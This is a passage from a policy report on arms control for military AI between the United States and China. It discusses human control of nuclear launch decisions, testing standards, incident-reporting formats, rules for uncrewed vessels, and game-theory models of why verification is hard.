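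A pledge about a country's own launch decisions does not stop that country from attacking a rival's nuclear command system. If an AI agent disrupted Sudland's early-warning network, Sudland's leaders might think Norland was blinding them before an attack. They would have less information for deciding how to respond, even if humans still made every decision.

Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Shanghai's Fudan University, addressed this danger in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* in September 2026. AsiaOne reports that Sisson wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Otherwise, a faulty or hijacked system might start an attack that looked deliberate.

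Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also proposes protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government had publicly endorsed these ideas by mid-September, two months before the two countries reached an understanding on AI in Shenzhen.

These red lines would prevent an accident but not a deliberate attack. A general could still order AI agents into the rival's nuclear command network, and the rival would have just as much reason to fear a first strike. Colin Kahl's proposed pledge is stronger because each country would promise not to use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems at all. As AI becomes standard in cyber operations, that would come close to a ban on hacking these systems. But it would not protect them from missiles or hackers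 working without AI.

All three proposals also need some way to tell which systems are off limits. An AI agent exploring a military network might not know that the network also carries nuclear orders. Sudland could give Norland a list, but that would reveal Sudland's most valuable targets. The two countries could instead name broad categories, such as early-warning satellites and their ground stations, which each side probably knows about already.

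In SIPRI's 2025 research, Su and colleagues find that no governance framework deals specifically with AI and nuclear weapons, and that existing initiatives concentrate on keeping a human in the loop. They want governments to examine how much human control is necessary and to set red lines for the type and extent of AI in nuclear and related systems. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, also consider ways to manage the risks beyond keeping a human in the loop.

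General rules for military AI do not easily fill these gaps. Many require AI to comply with the laws of war, for example, but Su and colleagues point out that this may be redundant for nuclear weapons, because it is hard to imagine any use of them that would comply. Rules on testing, training and accountability are better suited to nuclear weapons.

The largest gap in existing pledges may be outside nuclear command. For example, none of them covers software that finds mobile missile launchers for conventional missiles to strike. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risks from AI in nuclear command alongside its effects on the nuclear balance and its use in non-nuclear weapons.

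### The same words for different practices

Jiang also wants the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different level of autonomy. The texts already vary: the Lima statement promises "control", the 2022 pledge promises "control and involvement", and the General Assembly resolution demands "control and oversight".

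Suppose Norland and Sudland both promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Norland, missiles launch only if an officer who has seen the original sensor data confirms a reported attack and the president then gives the order. In Sudland, the president has approved in advance a rule that software will launch the missiles if sensors detect a nuclear explosion and the capital is silent for 20 minutes. Sudland's diplomats call this human control because a person approved the rule and can cancel it.

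During a border crisis, Norland jams Sudland's military communications to slow its army. Norland's generals accept the risk because they assume someone in Sudland would still have to decide to launch. But the jamming cuts off the capital, which meets one of the rule's two conditions, and a false sensor reading would now be enough to start a nuclear war. Both governments meant what they said, but Norland's generals relied on a safeguard that Sudland did not have.

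The Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, that falls between these two. It could send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. Whether that counts as control over "the decision" depends on whether the decision is made when leaders activate the system or when the officers act.

A useful definition would therefore have to specify when a person must decide, who that person may be, what information they must have and whether they can refuse. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has taken a more modest step. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the two teams saw a need for parallel glossaries, one American and one Chinese, so that each side could understand exactly what the other meant. Such glossaries can reveal a disagreement like the one between Norland and Sudland, but governments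 would still have to resolve it.

Governments have a good reason not to disclose exactly who can order a launch and how quickly, since those details would help an enemy plan an attack on the leadership. A list of forbidden practices would reveal less. For example, both countries could promise that no software will launch weapons under a standing order, and that no single AI model will produce both a warning and its confirmation. The first promise would rule out Sudland's system, and the second would preserve an independent check during assessment.

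### What a rival could check

A rival cannot reliably verify any of these limits on AI. Inspectors could watch officers turn keys in a launch exercise, but they could not rule out that software they had never seen could also launch the missiles. No nuclear power is likely to show a rival its launch software, since the rival could search it for weaknesses.

Attacks on nuclear command systems leave more evidence, because the victim may find the attacker's code. But the code probably would not show whether a person had ordered the attack, which Sisson's rule depends on, and it might not show whether AI was involved, which Kahl's pledge depends on. A promise not to interfere with these systems by any means would be easier to check, since any interference traced to the other side would break it. But both countries would have to give up attacks they might want to make in a war, and spying on a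 network can look much like preparing to disable it.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Some need not involve AI. For example, storing warheads apart from missiles gives people more time to discover that a warning was false, and satellites might detect crews bringing the warheads out. But the United States and Russia keep missiles ready partly because they fear losing them in a surprise attack. A country that armed its missiles during a crisis could also frighten its rival into doing the same.

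An unverifiable pledge can still be worth having if governments gain little by breaking it. That is mostly true of a pledge to keep AI out of the launch decision, because leaders want to keep that power themselves. A government might automate retaliation to convince an enemy that killing its leaders would not prevent a response. But a secret system would not deter an enemy that did not know about it, and it would add the risk of an accidental launch. A government that badly feared such an attack might still build one secretly to make sure it could retaliate.

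An unverified promise not to carry out cyberattacks on nuclear command systems deserves less trust than an unverified promise to keep humans in charge of launches. Such attacks work best in secret, and a successful one could give the attacker a great advantage at the start of a war.

Pledges also have some effect at home, where an officer who thinks a new warning system leaves too little room for human judgement can point to the president's promise. Abroad, pledges give diplomats a place to start when other agreements are failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may be easier to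 reach than agreements in other areas of AI or nuclear policy.

A rival may read too much into a vague pledge, as Norland's generals did. Governments could reduce that risk by publishing the kind of policy the General Assembly asked for and stating which steps, from warning to execution, a person must carry out. Rivals still could not inspect the software, but a leaked document, a defector or a budget request might contradict a specific claim. A broken promise of "human control" is much harder to detect when nobody has agreed what the term means.

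## What can common technical standards do?

A technical standard is a written specification that lets different people build, test or describe something in the same way. Standards set the size of shipping containers, the colours of ships' lights and the code an aircraft transmits in an emergency. Most are voluntary, but a government can make one compulsory by putting it in a law or a contract.

Four kinds of standard could make a crisis over military AI less likely:

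- Shared terms and failure categories help two governments describe the same event in the same words.
- Test methods help engineers find faults before a system enters service.
- Rules for signalling and giving way help rival machines pass each other without alarming anyone.
- Incident-report formats help a government explain a fault quickly, with evidence the other side can examine.

Standards can also make a vague promise specific. Two governments may never agree on what "human control" means, but they could agree that an operator must be able to stop an armed boat within ten seconds. Each could then test whether its own boats meet that limit.

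### Shared terms and failure categories

Suppose one of Norland's drones loses its satellite signal, drifts across the strait and films a Sudland naval base. Norland reports a "loss of control". Sudland's officers use that phrase for a drone that hackers have taken over, so they start jamming every Norland drone in range. If both sides had shared a category such as "navigation fault, weapons unaffected", Sudland would have had less reason to jam the other drones.

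Colin Kahl's proposed list of failures and incidents would serve this purpose. In the same exchange with Sisson, Sun Chenghao suggests classifying risks by cause: a government's decision, a non-state group's act or a technical flaw. Leaders would most want to know which of these was behind an unexplained attack.

The United States and China had no mutually agreed glossary of military AI terms as of October 2025, according to Jeong and Yeo's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). They do share a civilian AI vocabulary, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). American, Chinese and Russian bodies all belong to the committee responsible for it. The vocabulary defines terms such as "neural network", but it would not help anyone decide whether a drone's behaviour was hostile.

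### Testing before deployment

Better testing can prevent accidents like the patrol-boat collision, provided that armed forces actually do the tests and delay systems that fail.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The directive's entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also lists a requirement that humans be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways.

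The Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025), which covers the testing and evaluation of AI-enabled systems, gives more detailed advice. It recommends bringing in testers early, because engineers keep refining a machine-learning model throughout its development. It also recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods, which use mathematics to establish what software can and cannot do.

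In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders gave speed higher priority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the barriers that his department now treats as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. A special team can waive requirements that are not set by law. The department accepts in its strategy, as quoted by Lawfare, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

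On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and required a review every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The same order reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026).

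Congress has pushed the other way. Lawfare reports that the 2026 defence act requires a framework, including testing procedures, for assessing all the Pentagon's major AI systems. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the following year's act, which would write test criteria for autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to make sure these weapons work against enemies who adapt. But the Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, and the draft still needed approval from the full Congress.

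China's policy is harder to compare. The Chinese government (2025) described its general position on AI security in an arms control white paper, but outsiders know little about how its armed forces test AI weapons. The Pentagon has also been largely unforthcoming, according to DefenseScoop, about how it has applied its directive to particular weapons. A Chinese official can therefore read the American rules without learning whether a given drone has passed any test.

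In February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a common certification standard for checking that AI projects comply with international law and the alliance's principles. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the deadline. Under the board's charter, the standard applies to NATO's own bodies once the board issues it, while member countries may choose whether to use the board's toolkits.

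NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 set the more modest goal of having "key elements" of an alliance-wide testing system in place. NATO planned to use a network of affiliated test centres and to develop baseline recommendations for testing and certification. This suggests that it was not yet close to a single certificate valid across the alliance.

Armed forces can also use civilian standards. ISO and IEC publish standards for managing and testing AI, and IEEE, an engineers' association, has one on the transparency of autonomous systems. A defence ministry could require any of them in a contract. But a general standard for testing AI does not specify how well a drone must tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat while an enemy jams its sensors.

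Some of the civilian methods are also immature. NIST, the American standards agency, acknowledges this in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, an outline that leaves specific methods to an appendix. A European Defence Agency white paper (2025) covers AI standards and testing for defence, including the work of a joint European and American group on AI in aviation. Aviation is a promising source of methods because its engineers have long experience certifying systems whose failure can kill people.

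### What experts from rival countries agreed

The best evidence that rivals could agree on test methods comes from a Track II dialogue. In December 2024, after nearly two years of work, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a set of 22 practices for testing military AI. Earlier meetings also included Russian participants, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

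The full list, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, recommends that armed forces test a system before and after deployment, and again before they move it to a different operational environment. They should also check whether operators can supervise it under operational conditions, and have red teams attack the assumptions behind its design. They should take special care with weapons that keep learning in service, because these can enter states that nobody has tested.

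The experts did not set numerical thresholds. For example, under one practice, armed forces would keep generative AI errors in critical systems within "negligible limits", which each testing plan would have to define. One country might accept one failure in 1,000 trials while another accepted only one in a million, and both could say they followed the practice.

### How many clean trials would be enough?

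Suppose Norland wants to show that its patrol vessels rarely do something dangerous when they meet another vessel. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often set this chance to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives about 3/*n*. This is called the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

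After 300 trials without a failure, then, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Norland would need about 30,000 such trials to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even then, a fleet with 100,000 encounters a year could still average ten failures a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Possible failures a year in 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
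| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 |

If each of ten pairs of vessels ran ten one-hour trials a day, 30,000 trials would take 300 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Even a vessel with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

Simulation makes it feasible to run that many tests, but the results then depend on how well the simulator represents the sea, the sensors and the other vessel. Under the 22 practices, each testing plan would therefore state how engineers will check the simulation.

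Norland could also fit the gun with a mechanical lock as a separate safeguard. Suppose the software wrongly signals the gun to fire in 1 encounter in 1,000, and the lock also fails in 1 in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both will happen in about one encounter in a million. Testing each part would take 3,000 trials without a failure, whereas showing a one-in-a-million rate for the whole vessel directly would take 3 million. For a gun that could start a war, a standard requiring an independent lock would be more useful than one demanding a very low error rate from the software alone.

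### What a passed test misses

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Thirty thousand encounters in calm water and daylight would provide almost no evidence of how a system performs in a storm at night. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on images of many landscapes but validated only in temperate parts of Europe. It might do badly in the tropics, even though its training included tropical images, because engineers kept adjusting it to perform well at the European test sites.

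An error that was rare in the trials could also become common once an enemy learned to trigger it with false signals.

A software update can also make old test results unreliable. If Norland updated its vessels every month and repeated the full test after each update, it would need 360,000 trials a year. It would probably save full retests for major updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are major. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that Directive 3000.09 requires review after "substantial" changes to a model but doesn't define "substantial". It also doesn't set how often to recheck models that keep learning. A shared standard could define a substantial change as, for instance, any change to the software that identifies targets or decides when to fire.

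The failure most likely to start a crisis may involve two systems that each work correctly. In the earlier example, Norland's drones treated jamming as an attack, and Sudland's boats treated targeting radar as one. Both systems could have passed every national test, because neither side had tested its machines against the other's.

If Norland had five versions of its software in service and Sudland had six, testing all 30 pairings 30,000 times each would take 900,000 trials. At least one side would also have to hand over working software, which neither would do. The two countries could instead publish a common set of encounters, such as a fast approach, a lost radio link or a sudden burst of jamming. Each would run its own machines through the set at home and tell the other only whether they had stayed within agreed limits. This would miss combinations nobody had thought of, but it would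 probably have caught the one between the drones and the boats.

### Signalling and giving way

Ships already have a common standard for avoiding each other. The international collision regulations of 1972 specify the lights a vessel must show and require two vessels meeting head-on to turn to starboard and every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing". They also apply to warships. The lookout rule is hard to apply to uncrewed vessels, since nobody aboard can see or hear.

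This has already caused friction between rivals. According to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, China and Iran argue that uncrewed vessels break maritime law and endanger sailors, and American adversaries use the mismatch to justify seizing US craft. In *Certifications and Exemptions Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (2008), the Department of the Navy announced that four of its uncrewed surface craft could not fully comply with those regulations because of their special construction and purpose. Clear rules for such vessels would remove a plausible legal excuse for seizing them, though they would not stop a government determined to do so.

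Navies also lacked a way to certify the software. Costello and Xu (2023) found that the US Navy had no approved process for certifying that an autonomous vessel could do the work of a qualified commanding officer and crew.

Merchant shipping has moved further. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the first global safety code for remotely operated and autonomous ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the code covers cargo ships and took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in 2032. In the meantime, countries will gain experience with the voluntary code.

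The code does not apply to warships. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, adds that an advanced draft defines autonomous ships as able to operate without human assistance but also requires human oversight, and acknowledges the tension without resolving it. Navies could still borrow much of the code. It sets goals and expected performance but leaves the design to the builder, so a navy could show that a vessel keeps clear of traffic without revealing how its software works.

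The IMO has also approved a successor to the system that ships use to broadcast their identity and position. The new system, which the agency expects to take effect in 2028, adds authentication to make false signals harder to send. A military version could let an uncrewed vessel broadcast "nobody aboard" in a form that a third country could not easily fake, although the vessel's owner could still lie.

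None of the 22 practices covers how two countries' machines should behave when they encounter each other. Rules for these encounters work only if both countries use the same ones, so a joint standard matters more here than in testing, where a country gains from good methods even if its rival ignores them.

### Reporting an incident

A government that says it destroyed an asset or killed someone by accident needs to offer some evidence. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that an official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants in talks between American and Chinese experts. They came to see that general principles were not enough if a country could not prove that such an act was an accident.

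An agreed format would specify what each machine must record and what its owner would hand over. For an armed vessel, this could include its position, the state of its weapons, the orders it received, how it classified any object it detected and the date of its last software update. The owner could remove images and technical details not needed to explain the event.

Norland could still rewrite the log before sharing it. To prevent this, each vessel could regularly send a neutral country a digital fingerprint of its log, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. The neutral country could not read the log from the fingerprint, but Sudland could later use the fingerprint to check that it had received the original file. The method would not expose a vessel that had recorded false information from the beginning, but doing that would take planning well before the incident.

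Countries would first have to decide what to investigate. The 22 practices include a suggestion that governments consider standards for "high consequence incidents". These standards would cover the type and severity of incidents, how to handle secret information, the repairs that follow and how much to disclose. The practices leave open whether anyone from outside the country should take part in an investigation.

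The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon keep its own record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses are especially valuable because near misses happen more often than disasters. If Norland saw that its vessels had turned the wrong way twelve times in a year without hitting anything, it could correct the fault before it caused a collision. A rival wouldn't see the record unless Norland shared it, but Norland would have better information for explaining a collision if one happened.

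Sun proposes error logs that would separate ordinary faults, such as a broken sensor, from decisions that engineers cannot explain. Unexplained decisions are the hardest to discuss with a rival, because a state that truthfully says it does not know why its system fired sounds evasive.

### Sharing methods but not code

Kahl proposes that the United States and China exchange their TEVV principles and documents describing their testing processes, but not their code. These documents might show who approves a system, under what conditions engineers test it, and what happens after an update. The proposal covers AI in weapons, command and control, and intelligence and surveillance.

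This could help in a crisis even though neither side could check that the other followed its own rules. Suppose Norland's documents require a full retest after any change to targeting software, and one of its vessels fires by mistake two days after such a change. Sudland would know to ask for the retest record. If Norland produced it, its claim of a malfunction would be more believable. If it could not, Sudland would learn that Norland was careless, which is alarming but better than believing that Norland had ordered an attack.

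Process documents reveal much less than test results. If Sudland learned that Norland's vessels misidentify 8 per cent of targets in fog, it could wait for fog to attack. Learning that Norland runs 2,000 trials in fog would give Sudland no such advantage. The objection that sharing exposes weaknesses is therefore strong for results but fairly weak for methods.

But sharing test documents could still reveal weaknesses. If the documents listed every condition that Norland tests in and left out heavy rain, Sudland might guess that Norland's vessels had trouble with rain. Kahl himself warns that transparency can create security weaknesses, real or perceived. The two sides could instead exchange general rules for choosing test conditions and keep the lists secret. The 22 practices similarly suggest that states consider publishing items such as their criteria for how severe an accident would be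 and how rigorous the testing must be.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a voluntary consortium to write and regularly revise international validation standards. They argue that countries could do this without disclosing sensitive details, because each government would test its weapons with its own personnel. They also suggest that the consortium could coordinate audits and verify compliance. That is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because an outside auditor would need to see what the government wanted to hide. Without outside audits, though, a rival would have little reason to trust a government's tests of its own weapons. The consortium could begin with the standards and leave audits to countries that trusted each other.

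### Defining weapons by what they do

Any agreement on autonomous weapons needs to specify which weapons it covers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think labels such as "fully autonomous" work badly because a drone can switch between modes. They would require extra oversight for any system that meets two criteria. First, the system must need machine learning to work, and the machine learning must create risks such as misidentifying targets or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, the system must play some part in targeting or the use of force, even if it only advises a human who makes the decision.

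Critics of the American definition of autonomous weapons complain that it is broad enough to include older weapons like heat-seeking missiles and naval mines. The proposed criteria would leave out the original Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1980s that seeks out radar transmitters, because its simple tracking made it fairly predictable. They would include software such as Maven, which recommends targets without firing at anything. CSIS similarly argues for treating the software that connects sensors, decisions and weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

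Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours updating the existing American terms, which have already spread into public debate, rather than starting again.

The two criteria would work well for a country's own testing, because its engineers know what is inside each system, but less well between rivals. Although Simmons-Edler and colleagues call their definition behaviour-based, the first criterion depends on the software's inner workings, which a rival usually cannot see. That criterion would also miss some dangerous machines. A patrol boat with the simple rule "fire if jammed" and no machine learning could start a fight as easily as a boat that uses machine learning.

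A stability agreement could define the weapons it covers by a test that both sides can watch. For instance, it could cover any armed craft that can still select and attack a target after its owner cuts the radio link. The owner would demonstrate the craft's behaviour on a range in front of the rival's observers. Like other checks on software, the test would verify compliance poorly, but both sides would at least know what the agreement prohibited.

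### Standards for allies and for rivals

Allies want common standards mainly so that their forces can fight together. NATO (2026) reports that its version of Maven reached full technical operation on 22 June 2026, and that a senior official stressed the need to share data under common standards. NATO's *Innovation and technology* describes a plan to bring new products into service within 24 months, partly by creating NATO "standards of approval". It also describes a planned marketplace for anti-drone systems that NATO has tested.

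Common technical standards prevent some accidents. If a Polish radar and a German missile battery classify drones the same way, the battery is less likely to shoot down an allied drone. But the standards also help NATO find and strike targets faster. Better-connected NATO forces may look more dangerous to Russia, however carefully NATO has tested their systems.

A standard shared with a rival can be much simpler than one shared with allies, who need to connect their networks and exchange data. Rivals need only agree on what their machines do when they meet and what each side will report afterwards. Russia could learn, for example, that NATO's uncrewed vessels always turn to starboard without learning anything about the network they use. NATO could also publish the parts of its standards that govern encounters, which would make its craft more predictable whether or not Russia did the same.

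Standards can also bring commercial and political advantages. If a country's companies already meet a new standard, they can sell their products sooner, and a requirement to use certain test centres can shut out competitors. Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, an opinion piece by three CNAS researchers, presents norm-setting as part of the contest with Beijing. It urges Washington to write common technical standards with its allies and suggests that leading on military AI could give the US an advantage to use against China. It also recommends working with China on shared risks, but Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder whether reducing those risks matters less to Washington than gaining an advantage.

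The two countries could reduce this problem by choosing standards that specify a result without prescribing the technology. A requirement to stop within ten seconds, unlike one to use particular communications software, favours no company. Limits on distance, speed and stopping time also have little commercial value, so they are easier to agree on than standards for data or software.

### When a rival shares a safety device

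The United States once deliberately shared an idea for making nuclear weapons safer with an enemy. In the early 1960s it began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly explained the purpose of the locks without revealing their design, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Soviet weapons later had locks too, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced this. In a 1971 agreement, both governments promised to maintain and improve their safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use.

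The lock was a good thing to share because it made an unauthorised launch less likely without making the weapon more accurate or destructive. Much AI testing makes weapons both safer and more effective. A method that stops a drone from mistaking a fishing boat for a warship also helps it hit warships, and Norland may not want Sudland's drones to improve. Rivals should therefore find it easiest to share ways of preventing a machine from acting, such as physical locks on guns, limits on where a vessel can go and automatic retreat when the radio link fails.

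No standard would restrain a government that intends to escalate. Such a government could attack with thoroughly tested drones, and the tests would only make the attack more effective. Predictable machines are also easier to exploit. If Sudland's captains learned that Norland's vessels always turned away at 2,000 metres, they could push the vessels out of the strait without firing a shot.

Norland would need crewed ships or diplomatic pressure to deal with that, since letting its machines push back would risk a collision again. But the standard would make Sudland's behaviour easier to recognise. A single approach that ignores the agreed distance could be a steering fault, but it would be hard to explain twenty in a month towards the same disputed reef as anything but policy.

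## Why is it hard for rival powers to agree?

The United States, China and Russia would all suffer from a war started by a faulty machine, and several of the measures described so far would require them to give up little. Yet they have jointly adopted very few of these measures. Mistrust is part of the reason, but even governments willing to risk trusting each other would need a way to detect cheating. The most reliable way is to let rivals inspect their weapons, which could make those weapons easier to defeat.

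### The security dilemma

Xiao Qian, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, replied to Sisson that competition between the United States and China over AI looks like a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself push the other to arm further. The American political scientist John Herz, who introduced the idea in 1950, traced the problem to the lack of any authority above states. With nobody to protect them, states have to guess what others intend, and they arm in case they guess wrong.

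According to Xiao, China's rise and programmes such as "Made in China 2025", its plan for high-tech industry, made American officials fear that their country would lose its lead. They tightened export controls and put several Chinese companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them. Washington said these measures protected national security, while China saw them as an attempt to contain it and deny it legitimate technological progress.

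The same suspicion extends to offers of cooperation. If Norland proposes a limit on drone swarms, Sudland will wonder whether Norland's own swarms are behind schedule. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a similar problem between two real rivals, the United States and China, with Washington unsure of China's aims and Chinese state media accusing the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

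Qi (2026), of Peking University, argues in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the situation is worse than a security dilemma. China and the United States each want to keep what they have, but each also hopes to use AI to change the balance in its own favour. Better information might calm two countries that only wanted to keep what they had, but it would do little to reassure rivals who also want to gain an advantage.

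Trust matters less when each side can detect cheating and respond to it. The American and Soviet navies did not trust each other when they agreed on rules for incidents at sea, but they could see each other's ships and complain about them. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is the only way forward, beginning with less sensitive subjects such as good practice in AI safety, but that probably asks for too much at the start.

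### How quickly must a rival notice?

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model from game theory, cooperation depends heavily on whether cheating can be detected. Suppose Norland and Sudland agree to keep a certain kind of AI out of their weapons. Each year, each country either keeps the agreement or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff *R* of 3. If both break it, each gets a payoff *P* of 1. If only one breaks it, that country gets a payoff *T* of 5 and the other gets 0.

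If they played for only one year, both would cheat, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does. Each would get 1, when both could have had 3 by keeping the agreement. Playing year after year can change this. Suppose each country keeps the agreement until it discovers that the other has broken it, and then races every year after that. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one.

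Keeping the agreement forever is then worth *R*/(1 − δ). If cheating goes unseen for *k* years, the cheater collects *T* in each of those years and *P* in every year afterwards. Comparing the two totals shows that restraint holds only when

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices cheating after one year, and at least about 0.84 if it takes four years. For a government with a δ of 0.8, keeping the agreement is worth 15 in total. Cheating is worth 9 if the rival notices after one year, but 16.8 if it takes four.

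| Years before the rival notices | Lowest δ if cheating alone pays 5 | Lowest δ if cheating alone pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Rival powers struggle to agree on limits for military AI partly because it is hard to monitor. A new missile needs test flights that other countries can track, but an engineer can load new targeting software into an existing drone without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

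The model leaves out a good deal, including the difference between noticing a violation and acting on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2014 but did not withdraw until 2019. For a state deciding whether to cheat, *k* includes those years of argument.

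The model also leaves out false alarms. If Norland's analysts mistook a harmless software test for cheating, the agreement would end for good. A more forgiving rule would let the agreement survive such mistakes, but it would also weaken the penalty for real cheating. And the model assumes that a rival can always respond to cheating by restoring an even race. If four years of secret work gave Sudland a permanent lead, Norland's response would come too late.

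The real rivalry also involves more than two countries. DiNanno (2026), who oversees arms control at the State Department, told the Senate that China used the years when New START limited American and Russian forces to expand its own arsenal at an unprecedented pace. An American official who believes this will see little value in any agreement that leaves a third country unrestricted.

### What inspectors would learn

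A country could shorten *k* by letting its rival inspect more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries seldom do this because inspectors who come to check for one weapon may also learn how to attack everything else on the base. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain arms races, according to the paper, since a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access.

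In their model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. The monitor needs some minimum chance of catching a violation, and that minimum is higher when a secret programme could succeed quickly or would greatly change the balance of power. But if the monitor learns too much about the other state's forces, it may prefer attacking them or building weapons against them to keeping the agreement. When the monitor cannot see enough from outside, a deal is possible only if inspections can give it the minimum chance of catching a violation without revealing too much about those forces.

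Suppose Norland needs four visits a year to Sudland's drone bases to be reasonably sure of catching a violation. But after two visits, its inspectors would know where Sudland's air defences are weak, so no number of visits would satisfy both countries. They might still reach a deal if Sudland moved the drones to a base where inspectors would learn nothing else of military value.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Both sides would save the cost of an arms race, and neither would lose anything by letting inspectors in. But this result assumes that enough access can make detection as reliable as the monitor needs. That assumption is reasonable for missiles but doubtful for software, because an owner can delete a program before a visit and copy it back afterwards.

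Arms control between the world wars fits this argument well. The great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow their construction, so nobody needed inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly to hide what the head of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning its small stocks of war material.

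Secrecy did much more harm to Iraq. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A country that refused to open its military AI to inspection could give the same impression even if it had nothing forbidden to hide.

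Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verification and secrecy, as they did for the INF Treaty. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed letting inspectors into a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. A similar device for AI would have to establish whether a drone can attack without permission while revealing nothing about how it finds targets.

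Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that inspects everything but reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and keep secrets, and what happened in Iraq gives weaker states reason to doubt that it would.

### Telling one machine from another

States can agree to control dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, as they have with rockets, ships and nuclear reactors. Agreement is harder when the military version of a technology is difficult to tell from the civilian one, because inspectors then have to look more closely. It is also harder when armed forces and companies use the technology widely, because inspectors would then see more unrelated secrets.

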